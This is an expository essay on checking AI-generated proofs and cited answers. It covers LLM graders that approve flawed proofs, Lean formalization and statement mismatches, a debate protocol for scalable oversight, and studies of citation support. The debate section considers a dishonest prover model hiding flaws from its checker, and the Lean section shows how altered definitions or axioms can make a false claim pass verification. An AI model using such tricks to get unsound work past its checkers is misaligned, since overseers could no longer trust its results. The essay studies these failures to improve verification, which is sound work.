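Naik and colleagues looked at flawed proofs that the graders had accepted and found two common causes. Sometimes the grader repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it. At other times it invented the missing argument and gave the writer credit for it, as a generous reader does with step 3 of the digit proof.

They had an AI coding agent search for instructions that would prevent this. Under one of the resulting prompts, called Proof Repair, the grader first repairs the proof, then marks it incorrect if the repair was more than trivial. In one case, a grader with ordinary instructions had supplied a core justification that the proof lacked. With Proof Repair, it reported that the case analysis was incomplete. In the digit proof, the grader would have to write down "r is not zero, because n is odd" and decide whether a proof may leave that out.

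Using twelve such prompts together, GPT-OSS-120B found the right error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, compared with 108 using the strictest prompt alone. GPT-5 Mini had identified the errors beforehand, and people checked only 15 of its descriptions. Completeness suffered, because some of these prompts rejected up to 37 per cent of correct proofs. Naik and colleagues therefore spread eight prompts over twelve calls, five of which used the same general instructions, and accepted a proof if at least eight calls approved it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one collection from 75.5 to 85.2 per cent, about the level of the leading models.

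### Requiring every verdict to agree

Moshkov and colleagues were stricter. During the search for a proof, two specially trained versions of their model each graded every candidate eight times, and the search stopped only if all sixteen verdicts gave full marks. Afterwards they tested this rule and others on 300 proofs, many of them difficult cases:

| Graders | Full marks needed | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
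|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Version trained by reinforcement | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Version trained on examples | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both trained versions | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The unanimous rule rejects four out of five correct proofs. This is tolerable in a search, because a rejected proof can still be revised, whereas accepting a flawed one ends the search. Someone with only one proof to check would learn very little from a rejection.

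Repeated checks help less here than in an interactive proof, because verdicts from closely related models aren't independent. One accepted proof relied on swapping columns in a way the problem did not allow, and an explicit counterexample refutes its conclusion. All three versions of the model gave the proof full marks eight times out of eight.

The 1.1 per cent figure may also be too low, because another jury of models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, decided which of the 300 proofs were correct. This jury and the system's own graders both gave the system's IMO solutions about 32 points, while the official graders gave 30. The whole difference came from two problems on which both groups of models credited unsound proofs, which Moshkov and colleagues call a shared blind spot.

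### Checking one step at a time

A grader can check a proof's steps in order instead of judging the whole proof at once. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that receives the problem and the steps so far, and determines whether the latest step is a valid inference if the earlier ones are correct. It accepts the proof if every step passes, and otherwise reports the first one that fails. This approach assumes that the problem and the preceding steps contain everything needed to judge the next one.

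Where the assumption holds, step checking helps a great deal. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a model writes a correct next step one time in ten. Its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one attempt is 1 in 10²⁰. With a perfect step checker, it can retry each step until one passes, which takes about 200 attempts on average. Balcan and colleagues prove that learned, imperfect checkers can also turn weak provers into strong ones. The rate of wrong proofs then depends on how often the checker accepts a bad step, while rejecting a good step mostly just adds another attempt. But aiming for no false acceptances can be a mistake, because in some of their examples allowing one more false acceptance prevents an arbitrarily large number of false rejections.

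Balcan and colleagues note that their definition does not require a proof to make progress. A page of true statements about powers of n, each following from the last, would pass at every step even though it proved nothing about digits.

It is also unclear what makes a step "valid". The inequality in step 3 of the digit proof is true because the problem says that n is odd, but the earlier steps don't establish it, so a checker could reasonably pass or fail the step. Balcan and colleagues assume that some ideal verifier always agrees with a human expert about each step. But the two annotators gave different marks to 42 per cent of Ospanov and colleagues' proofs, which suggests that experts do not all apply the same standard.

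Proofs also don't always run in order. A writer may state a claim and justify it a paragraph later, or deal with an apparent contradiction at the end. Naik and colleagues found that prompting models to check each step strictly made the models reject many correct proofs, and the researchers suspect that the models missed this wider structure. Mahdavi and colleagues found that splitting proofs into steps and judging each separately did not improve performance.

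### Certifying an answer or declining to

A system that checks steps can also refuse to answer when the check fails. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead of this approach with open models in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* One model answers a question, and another rewrites the answer as a chain of small steps. Each step must rest on a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Model judges check the steps, and the system either certifies the answer or declines to answer after a limited number of repairs.

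The steps are very small. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes sixteen steps in a sample chain from the group's earlier work. A judge rejected the second step because it shortened the label "Assumption H (for contradiction)" to "Assumption H", but a filter for pedantic objections overturned the rejection.

Most of the test questions asked for an answer, not a proof, so Gupta and colleagues could compare certified answers with a key. These are the results for their strongest combination of models:

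| Questions | Right without checking | Share certified | Right among certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.3% | 35.0% | 87.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 48.9% | 21.1% | 94.7% |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 96.7% | 86.7% | 98.5% |

Certified answers to the two harder sets were much more likely to be right, but the system left most questions unanswered. The easier set had little room for improvement. The AIME figure is based on only 19 certified answers.

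Checking a science question used about 8.5 times as many output tokens as answering it once. Asking the solver eight times and accepting an answer only if all eight attempts agreed would use a similar number. This voting method answered 35 of the 100 questions and got 29 right, or 83 per cent. The step checker was 4.8 percentage points more accurate at the same coverage, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5, so either method could be the more accurate. Voting doesn't give the reader an argument to inspect, so the extra tokens used for step checking have to be justified mainly by the quality of the chain.

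Few questions on the AIME went unanswered because of a judge's verdict. Of 90 attempts, 69 ended in a technical failure and only two in a recorded refusal. In a separate run on 100 science questions, 88 attempts finished, but in 67 of those the chain never reached a judge, usually because the rewriting model had produced an invalid chain. A user who took "declined" to mean "probably wrong" would usually be mistaken, because the usual cause was a formatting error.

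The certified chains were also less reliable than the answers they supported. Gupta and colleagues gave the 105 certified science chains to an outside model without the answer key. The model accepted 71 of them, although 92 of the answers were right. It rejected the chains for 25 correct answers. No person checked the chains, so some of these rejections may be the model's mistakes or the result of details left out of the version it saw.

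When a judge objects to a missing premise, the system can add the premise as a "convention". It did this for almost half of the certified science answers, and 78 per cent of those were right, compared with 96 per cent of the certified answers without added premises. The two groups contain different questions, so the added premises may not have caused the difference. But an answer that depends on an added premise is certified only for readers who accept that premise, and the judges that decided whether a premise was standard were also language models. Gupta and colleagues suggest translating some of the chains into Lean to test the judges independently.

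## Long research proofs and their Lean versions

Gupta and colleagues suggested translating some of their certified arguments into Lean as an independent test. OpenAI has made such translations for research mathematics on a much larger scale. On 6 October 2026, it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with Lean proofs of many of the results. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. On average, each result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

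### The results without a Lean proof

Techno-Science reports in *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof, which is about 156 results if each family has one main result. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors, and promised to correct any errors and add more Lean proofs over time. In August, it had released ten results that all had Lean proofs, and it took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

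The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

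Mathematicians have so far judged only small parts of the collection. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty number theory manuscripts. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The advisory group OpenAI consulted about the release stressed that its involvement did not validate the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

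Many of the manuscripts are also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". An expert who can't follow a proof can't use it as a certificate, even if every line is true.

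### What the small checking program establishes

Lean's kernel is a small program that checks each inference in a proof. If it accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, given the definitions in the file. The kernel serves the same purpose for any theorem that can be stated in Lean as Amit and colleagues' hand-written verifier did for divisors. But it cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

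Take the claim that 8,051 is not the sum of two squares. In Lean, one can state it like this:

```
theorem t : ¬ ∃ a b : ℕ, a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 = 8051
```

The symbols ¬ ∃ mean "there are no", and ℕ is the set of whole numbers from 0 upwards. The full file would continue with a proof, such as the argument about remainders on division by 4. With 8,053, which is a sum of two squares, in place of 8,051, the statement is false and no proof of it should get past the kernel. A small change makes it provable:

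```
theorem u : ¬ ∃ a : ℕ, a ^ 2 + a ^ 2 = 8053
```

Without the variable b, the theorem now states only that 8,053 is not twice a square, which is true because 8,053 is odd. Someone could publish this theorem and its valid Lean proof beside the sentence "8,053 is not the sum of two squares", which would still be false.

The error is harder to see when it is in a definition:

```
def SumOfTwoSquares (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ a : ℕ, a ^ 2 + a ^ 2 = n
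theorem v : ¬ SumOfTwoSquares 8053
```

The last line looks exactly like the false sentence, and a reader who skips the definition has no reason to doubt it. Someone could also leave the original statement alone and add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof:

```
axiom remainder_rule (n : ℕ) (h : n % 8 = 5) :
  ¬ ∃ a b : ℕ, a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 = n
```

A generous reader might supply this false rule about remainders as an axiom. Since 8,053 leaves remainder 5 on division by 8, the false claim about it follows from the rule. So does every other claim, because 5 = 1² + 2² contradicts the rule.

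A person who receives a Lean proof therefore still has to read three things:

- The statement, including every assumption and the type of every variable.
- The definitions it uses, and the definitions behind those, until they reach ones that people already trust.
- The list of axioms the proof relies on, which Lean can print.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), which discusses OpenAI's August release, also warns about two commands. One is "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof, and the other is "native_decide", which relies on compiled code that the kernel does not check. Nobody has to read the proof itself, however long it is.

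### Seventeen million lines in a day

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis put this kind of checking to an extreme test. The hypothesis concerns a function closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines that he had developed with the company's model Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared it correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had checked four things:

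1. The formal statement is right. It was already in Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics, and specialists had vetted it there.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

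The fourth check addresses possible bugs in the kernel. Two of the additional checkers come with formal proofs that, if set theory is consistent, they cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland's log of the checks shows that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

Alpöge did not have to write the statement, which helped greatly. A prover who writes both the statement and the proof has many more chances to prove the wrong thing, by accident or on purpose.

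The proof can be checked, but it is very hard to understand. IBTimes Australia reports in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understood the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

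### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and another of the Clay Institute's problems is whether a smooth flow can break down. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced on 8 September that an internal system had proved that it can. In the proof, a smooth force drives a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid's energy stays finite, but after a finite time it develops a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite. The institute poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI claims to have proved the two that amount to a disproof of smoothness, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

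OpenAI published a paper in prose with a Lean proof, and described the Lean code as a formalization of the paper's results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they differ. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns a function F and the solution N⁻¹F of an equation that involves F. To bound the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F, the paper uses the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem needs one more:

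paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The Lean bound is weaker than the paper's because the two proofs add up different infinite series. If m is 0, and F and its first four derivatives are small but its fifth derivative is enormous, the paper's bound shows that N⁻¹F is small, while the Lean bound shows almost nothing. The Lean version of another bound, on the effect of pressure, contains an extra quantity and rests on a substantially different argument.

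Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, only that the Lean code gives no assurance that it is right. A much smaller example shows how the two can come apart. The polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. A bad proof factors it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which can't be right, because at x = 0 this gives −1 and p(0) is 1. When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to write this proof in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced code that compiled. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but the user's proof was still wrong. The model had supplied the right argument itself, like Naik and colleagues' overly generous graders.

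Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), so no program can do it. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but people can still compare a particular lemma with its Lean version. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about Lemma 8.6, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes, and a reader can confirm this by looking at the two formulas.

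The mismatch is unlikely to be fatal to the theorem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes that the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Clay Institute has called the problem "apparently" solved and says that the proof still needs checking. So there is good reason to believe the theorem, but someone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in other work can't rely on the Lean code for it and has to check the paper's argument. (A separate Navier–Stokes claim followed in November. Nobody outside the team behind it had checked it when Hindustan Times published *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.)

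### What formalizing costs compared with reading

OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to formalize and verify it in Lean, according to the company's account in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Formalizing added about a fifth to the time. OpenAI put the Navier–Stokes work at about 130 billion output tokens and millions of dollars, but gave no separate figure for the Lean proof. Mathematicians reading the prose proof were still trying to follow it about two months later.

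OpenAI announced another proof on 26 October, showing that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a consistent mathematical object. This is the first half of another Clay problem. The prose proof has 1,147 pages and the Lean version about a million lines. Mint reports in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that a committee of five physicists checked that the Lean version corresponded to the problem and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. They published the Lean code but not the prose, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand".

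At an assumed ten pages a day, one person would need about 115 working days to read all 1,147 pages and could still miss a sign error. The committee avoided most of this work because it only had to decide whether the formal statement was the right one. That decision probably took longer than it did for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already contained a vetted statement of the hypothesis, whereas "Yang–Mills theory exists" must be spelled out in much more detail before a computer can check it.

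Formalization moves most of the work from the reader to the prover, as a certificate should. But the prover has to be able to do it. More than half of the main results in the October collection have no Lean proof, and arguments that rest on human judgement, such as legal or medical ones, may have no exact formal statement.

### Letting two models argue over one step

A method from 2023 deals with arguments in prose that are too long for one person to check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, start from a check that people could carry out if they had enough time. It has T steps, some of which call for human judgement. Two models, A and B, then compete so that a judge has to look at only one of those steps:

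1. A claims that something is true and supplies a witness, such as a solution with an argument for it.
2. A writes out a transcript of the whole check, step by step, ending in "accept".
3. B names one step that it says is wrong.
4. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on. If the step is wrong, B wins, and otherwise A does.

If the claim is false, no witness can pass the full check, so any transcript that ends in "accept" contains a false entry, which an honest B can find by running the check itself. If the claim is true and A is honest, every entry is correct, so B loses whichever one it names. In the olympiad proof that never used the word "odd", B would name step 3 and point out that the remainder might be zero. The judge would then only have to decide whether anything before that step rules this out.

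Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of human judgements stays constant however large T is. The judge's time grows with l log T, where l is the amount of text needed for one judgement. If T rises from a thousand to a billion, log T only triples. The method is "doubly efficient" because the honest model's work is also limited, to roughly the amount of computation needed for the full check. In earlier theories of debate, both models had unlimited computing power.

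This would not work in general with a single prover, because the main theorems about interactive proofs, including the PCP theorem, do not hold when the check relies on a black box such as human judgement. An opponent who wants to expose the error compensates for this.

### When the judges disagree

The simple protocol assumes that a question always gets the same human answer. For questions people answer differently, A has to state the probability that a person would say yes. Suppose A is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and excludes one because it expects three quarters of people to see a clear flaw in it. If B objects, the organisers ask many people whether they see a clear flaw, and A wins if the share who say yes is close enough to three quarters.

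This version also requires that small changes in people's judgements change the final outcome only slightly. If each judgement shifts by at most ε, the probability that the check accepts must shift by at most Kε, for some number K. The judge then needs a number of answers proportional to K², so the method saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of T.

An ordinary proof doesn't meet this condition if one bad step invalidates it. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps. If a reader approves each step with probability 99.99 per cent, the chance that all of them pass is about 90 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step, it is 37 per cent. A drop of 0.09 percentage points per step therefore lowers the chance by about 54 points, so K is at least about 600, far above the square root of 1,000, which is about 32. Taking a majority vote on every step would lower K, but only if most people agree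 about each step.

The number of human judgements is constant but can be very large. With K = 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million human answers about the disputed step. Most of these are probably there to make the proof easier, and a practical version might need far fewer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved this theorem in Lean, with different constants, and advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean constants.

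### Whether real manuscripts meet the assumptions

Debate seems well suited to catching an error like the one behind the three withdrawals, because a wrong sign is hard to find in a long manuscript but easy to confirm once someone points to it. The problem would be harder to catch in the two dependent manuscripts, where the judge might see only a step that correctly applies a faulty construction from the first. B would have to name the faulty line in the first manuscript, so the transcript would have to include everything a proof relies on. Some of OpenAI's 14 revisions made such dependencies clearer, which suggests that the original versions did not always record them clearly.

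The method also needs an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. Many manuscripts do not spell one out. The Navier–Stokes paper argues for its bound in Lemma 8.6 in a few sentences and concludes, "This proves (8.19), smoothness, and uniqueness after fixing the zero Fourier coefficient." A specialist might accept that as one step, but most other mathematicians would need A to break it into many smaller ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what to do when there is no transcript of manageable length that people can check.

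They also leave open what happens if the judge is wrong about some questions. This is a serious gap for research mathematics, where only a few specialists may be able to judge a step. Even on olympiad proofs, Ospanov and colleagues' annotators often disagreed.

Finally, B has to find the error. GPT-6 Astra found the extra derivative, so a model can sometimes do this in a real research paper, but Bastounis and colleagues had told it which lemma to examine. If A and B shared a blind spot, as Moshkov and colleagues' graders did, B would not object and the false claim would win. A dishonest A might also write an argument whose flaw would take B too long to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that B can carry out the full check, but no one has shown that B can do so for the longest of these manuscripts.

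Lean's kernel checks every step of a Lean proof, so the proof's validity needs no debate. A debate could still help settle whether the Lean version matches the prose. Debater B would name a lemma that differs between the two, and the judge would compare the two formulas.

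## Factual answers that cite their sources

The evidence for a claim about the world lies outside the answer, so the answer can only point to it, usually with a link or a quotation. For example, no proof can settle whether a new railway timetable reduced delays the way one can settle whether 8,051 is the sum of two squares. The reader hopes to confirm a cited claim in a minute or two without repeating the research.

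### Four things to check

Suppose someone asks whether the timetable worked, and a model answers: "Yes. The new timetable cut delays by a fifth. According to the railway's annual report, 'Ten per cent of trains ran late in 2024 and eight per cent in 2025.'"

| Check | Result for this invented answer | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Yes | A program can follow the link. |
| Does it contain what the answer attributes to it? | Yes, word for word | A program can search the text. |
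| Does it support the whole claim? | No. It gives the size of the fall but not the cause. | A person or a model has to read the passage and judge. |
| Is it right? | Unknown | Somebody has to find out how the railway counted late trains. |

A fall from 10 to 8 per cent is a fall of a fifth, and the gap is easy to miss because the number matches. A mild winter could have produced the same figures.

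The last two checks are independent. The timetable may have worked, in which case the claim is true even though the citation doesn't support it. If in 2025 the railway stopped counting cancelled trains as late, the claim that delays fell by a fifth could be false even if the report fully supports it.

### From exact quotations to audits of search engines

GopherCite, an early system described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick and colleagues, 2022), checked the wording of its quotations automatically. When the model used a special syntax for quoting, the software allowed only text that appeared word for word in a retrieved document. Menick and colleagues chose quotations over links because a reader can judge a short passage faster than a whole web page. But an exact quotation can still be irrelevant, or omit a qualification in the source's next sentence.

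Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check the answers of four search engines that respond in prose with citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 per cent of the sentences, and 74.5 per cent of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. An engine could raise the second figure by citing sources only for the sentences that are easiest to support, but this would lower the first.

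### How often citations support their sentences

Software can easily test whether a link works. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten models and research agents. Depending on the system, 3 to 13 per cent of the links were dead and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so the systems had probably invented them. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program for testing links, confirmed dead links fell to under 1 per cent of the links in the final answers. The program couldn't classify another 10 to 20 per cent because of timeouts, paywalls and sites that block automated visitors.

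Citations fail much more often on factual support than on working links or relevance. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. Another model then judged whether each cited page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. For the eleven commercial models, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and at least 80 per cent of the pages were relevant, but only 39 to 77 per cent of the citations passed the factual check.

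More searching made the results worse. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score on the factual check fell from 79 to 17 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80 to 58 per cent. Part of this decline may come from the method, which treats a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it. A longer report with fewer citations per paragraph would therefore score worse. The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions Onweller and colleagues describe, because the models' reported success rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 questions per model.

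Two studies of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, differ widely on how many claims are supported. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026) found support for 89 per cent of claims, while Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026) found support for about half.

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
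| Period | March and April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Questions | 55,393 trending searches, about half on sport | 3,611 health questions |
| Overviews examined | 7,583 | 3,474 |
| Text tested | 98,020 single facts | 12,175 cited statements |
| Compared with | All the pages the overview cites | The pages cited for the statement |
| Judge | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a language model | HallOumi, a model trained to check support |
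| Supported | 89.0% | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction |

In Xu and colleagues' study, the cited pages conflicted with 4.1 per cent of the claims and did not address another 7.0 per cent. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to the cited pages it looped around the Moon without entering orbit. The judge's labels matched those of human annotators in 98 of 100 test cases. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram were among the five most cited sites, but the researchers did not collect social media pages, so some of the missing support may have been on those sites.

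In a sample of 100 statements, human coders classified 67 as supported and HallOumi classified 54. Agnoli and colleagues used this comparison to correct their result, but the sample was small, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 45 to 69 per cent. In one case on which the coders and HallOumi agreed, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

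Agnoli and colleagues attribute the gap between the studies to Xu and colleagues' simpler questions and different judge. The choice of pages to check probably matters too, because an overview typically cites eight pages and Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any of them supported it. A reader who opens only the page cited for a sentence may not find the support. Agnoli and colleagues' figure is therefore closer to what a certificate should offer, but it leaves out factual statements with no citation, which made up another 21 per cent of the text. Overviews without any citations were also most common for the riskiest questions (17.6 per cent, compared with 6.4 per cent for the least risky).

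Results also depend on what counts as support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) used a model to assess 4,649 citations to real sources in answers to unsolved biomedical questions. The model rated 37 per cent as supporting the claim, 47 per cent as supporting part of it and 16 per cent as pointing to the wrong paper. It was given only titles and abstracts, so the full papers may have supported more of the claims.

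Whole answers are fully supported less often than individual statements are. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues, who found that about 30 per cent of statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support. Across seven models, 50 to 90 per cent of answers were not fully supported. If each statement has an independent 70 per cent chance of support, a five-statement answer has a 17 per cent chance of being fully supported.

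Models did most of the judging in these studies, but people have found similar problems. In a study by the European Broadcasting Union, journalists graded more than 3,000 chatbot answers about the news and found serious sourcing problems in 31 per cent, according to Castanet's *AI chatbots make mistakes with news content nearly half of the time*.

### Supported answers are not always better answers

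Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score the overviews against doctors' lists of what a good answer to each question should contain and avoid. Overviews whose citations supported them well were no more accurate than the others (a correlation of 0.01), and overviews without citations scored about as well on accuracy and completeness as those with them.

Most of the lost accuracy points were for missing content. Checking every citation in an answer would not reveal a missing warning. Where the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22 per cent of the overviews made at least one such claim.

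One possible explanation is that the model writes an answer from memory and then looks for pages that fit. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* also cites an experiment by van Dort and Heuss, who found that a model can cite a passage even when its statement did not come from there. A citation is therefore not evidence that the model used the page, but a page found afterwards can still be a good certificate, like the coefficients that Amit and colleagues' model wrote after each divisor.

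A language model may have written the cited page. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) classed about 16 per cent of the retrievable pages cited by AI search engines as AI-generated. Such a page may be accurate, but if nobody has checked it, a model could cite another model's mistake as evidence.

### What other methods give the reader

*SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) surveys 121 works to see what a fact-checking system could provide besides a verdict. ("SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge".) The paper calls the missing item a warrant. A warrant is separate from the verdict, can be checked by a second party, and states what the method guarantees and on what grounds. Different methods give the second party different things to check.

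| Question | What the second party receives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did a certain person hold office in 2019? | The recorded terms of office and the chain of rules leading to the answer | The formal question may differ from the one the person asked. |
| Which of five conflicting accident reports cannot all be right? | The smallest group of reports that contradict each other | The conflict may come from the way somebody encoded the reports. |
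| Could rewording a claim change a model's verdict? | A proof that no rewording from a defined set does so, or an example that does | An attacker may use a change outside that set. |
| When should a checker decline to answer? | A threshold that probably keeps errors among accepted answers below a chosen rate | New questions may differ from those used to set the threshold. |

A source's credibility rating provides none of these. It is another verdict given without evidence, about the source instead of the claim. Only 30 of the 121 works apply such methods directly to fact-checking or related problems, while 57 describe methods from other fields that might help.

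### Proofs that stay in ordinary language

Translating a sentence into formal logic can change its meaning. Natural logic avoids this by working on the sentence itself. A proof starts from the evidence and replaces one phrase at a time until it reaches the claim. Each replacement has a label, such as "equivalent", "more general" or "incompatible", and fixed rules turn the sequence of labels into a verdict.

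Suppose the evidence is "The company built a steel bridge in May 1932" and the claim is "The company built a bridge in the 1930s."

| Replacement | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "a steel bridge" becomes "a bridge" | More general | The company built a bridge in May 1932. |
| "in May 1932" becomes "in the 1930s" | More general | The company built a bridge in the 1930s. |

Each replacement preserves truth, so the evidence supports the claim. The rules must account for the surrounding words. If the company built *no* steel bridge in May 1932, it doesn't follow that it built no bridge in the 1930s, because "no" reverses the direction in which replacements preserve truth.

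*ProoFVer* (2021) describes a system whose verdict depends only on a sequence of labels for pairs of phrases. Its proofs are faithful by construction because the displayed steps determine the verdict. But a trained model still has to choose the labels. *QA-NatVer* (2023), for example, chooses each label by question answering.

Suppose the evidence is that the company built its *first* steel bridge in 1932, and the claim is that it built its *first* bridge in 1932. A model might again label the change from "steel bridge" to "bridge" as a generalization, and the rules would return "supported". But the claim could still be false, because the company may have built a wooden bridge in 1890. The proof would be faithful but invalid, although a reader could see which step to dispute.

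### A valid derivation of the wrong claim

Kekatos and colleagues use the claim "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025" to show how much a sentence can leave unspecified. Before checking the arithmetic, someone has to determine which people, dates, measure and version of the data the claim refers to.

In an invented example, the unemployment rate fell from 5.0 to 4.5 per cent. A program can derive the claim that unemployment fell by 10 per cent, since (5.0 − 4.5)/5.0 = 0.10, and anyone can repeat the calculation. But if the workforce grew that year, the number of unemployed people might have fallen only from 25,000 to 23,500, or 6 per cent. Someone who wanted to know about the number of people would get a correct derivation of the answer to a different question, much like a valid Lean proof of the wrong statement. Kekatos and colleagues call this a "confidently wrong certificate",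 and found no study of how often it happens in fact-checking.

An answer can mislead even if its translation is correct. Kekatos and colleagues cite Chan and colleagues' objection that readers infer more from a sentence than it logically implies. For example, "Delays fell by a fifth after the new timetable began" could be true and fully supported by the railway's report, but many readers would conclude that the timetable caused the drop.

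### Why a quotation is not an NP witness

At first sight, a quotation resembles a witness. Let x be the claim and w a quotation with its location. The verifier accepts if the quotation appears at that location and supports x. Checking both conditions takes far less work than researching the question.

Soundness requires the verifier to reject a false claim whatever certificate the prover sends. A model that cites sources acts as the prover and can search the whole literature for a source that passes. Suppose researchers test a useless treatment in 20 independent studies, each with a 5 per cent chance of finding a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one finds a benefit is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The model could then accurately quote that study as evidence that the treatment works, and leave out the studies that found no benefit.

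A mathematical witness remains conclusive whatever else the reader learns. Once someone has multiplied 83 by 97 and got 8,051, no further information can make 8,051 prime. Evidence for a factual claim, however, can weaken as the reader learns more, because a study that looks convincing alone may carry little weight beside nineteen others. To be as conclusive, an answer that cites evidence would also have to show that no stronger contrary evidence exists, which is hard to do.

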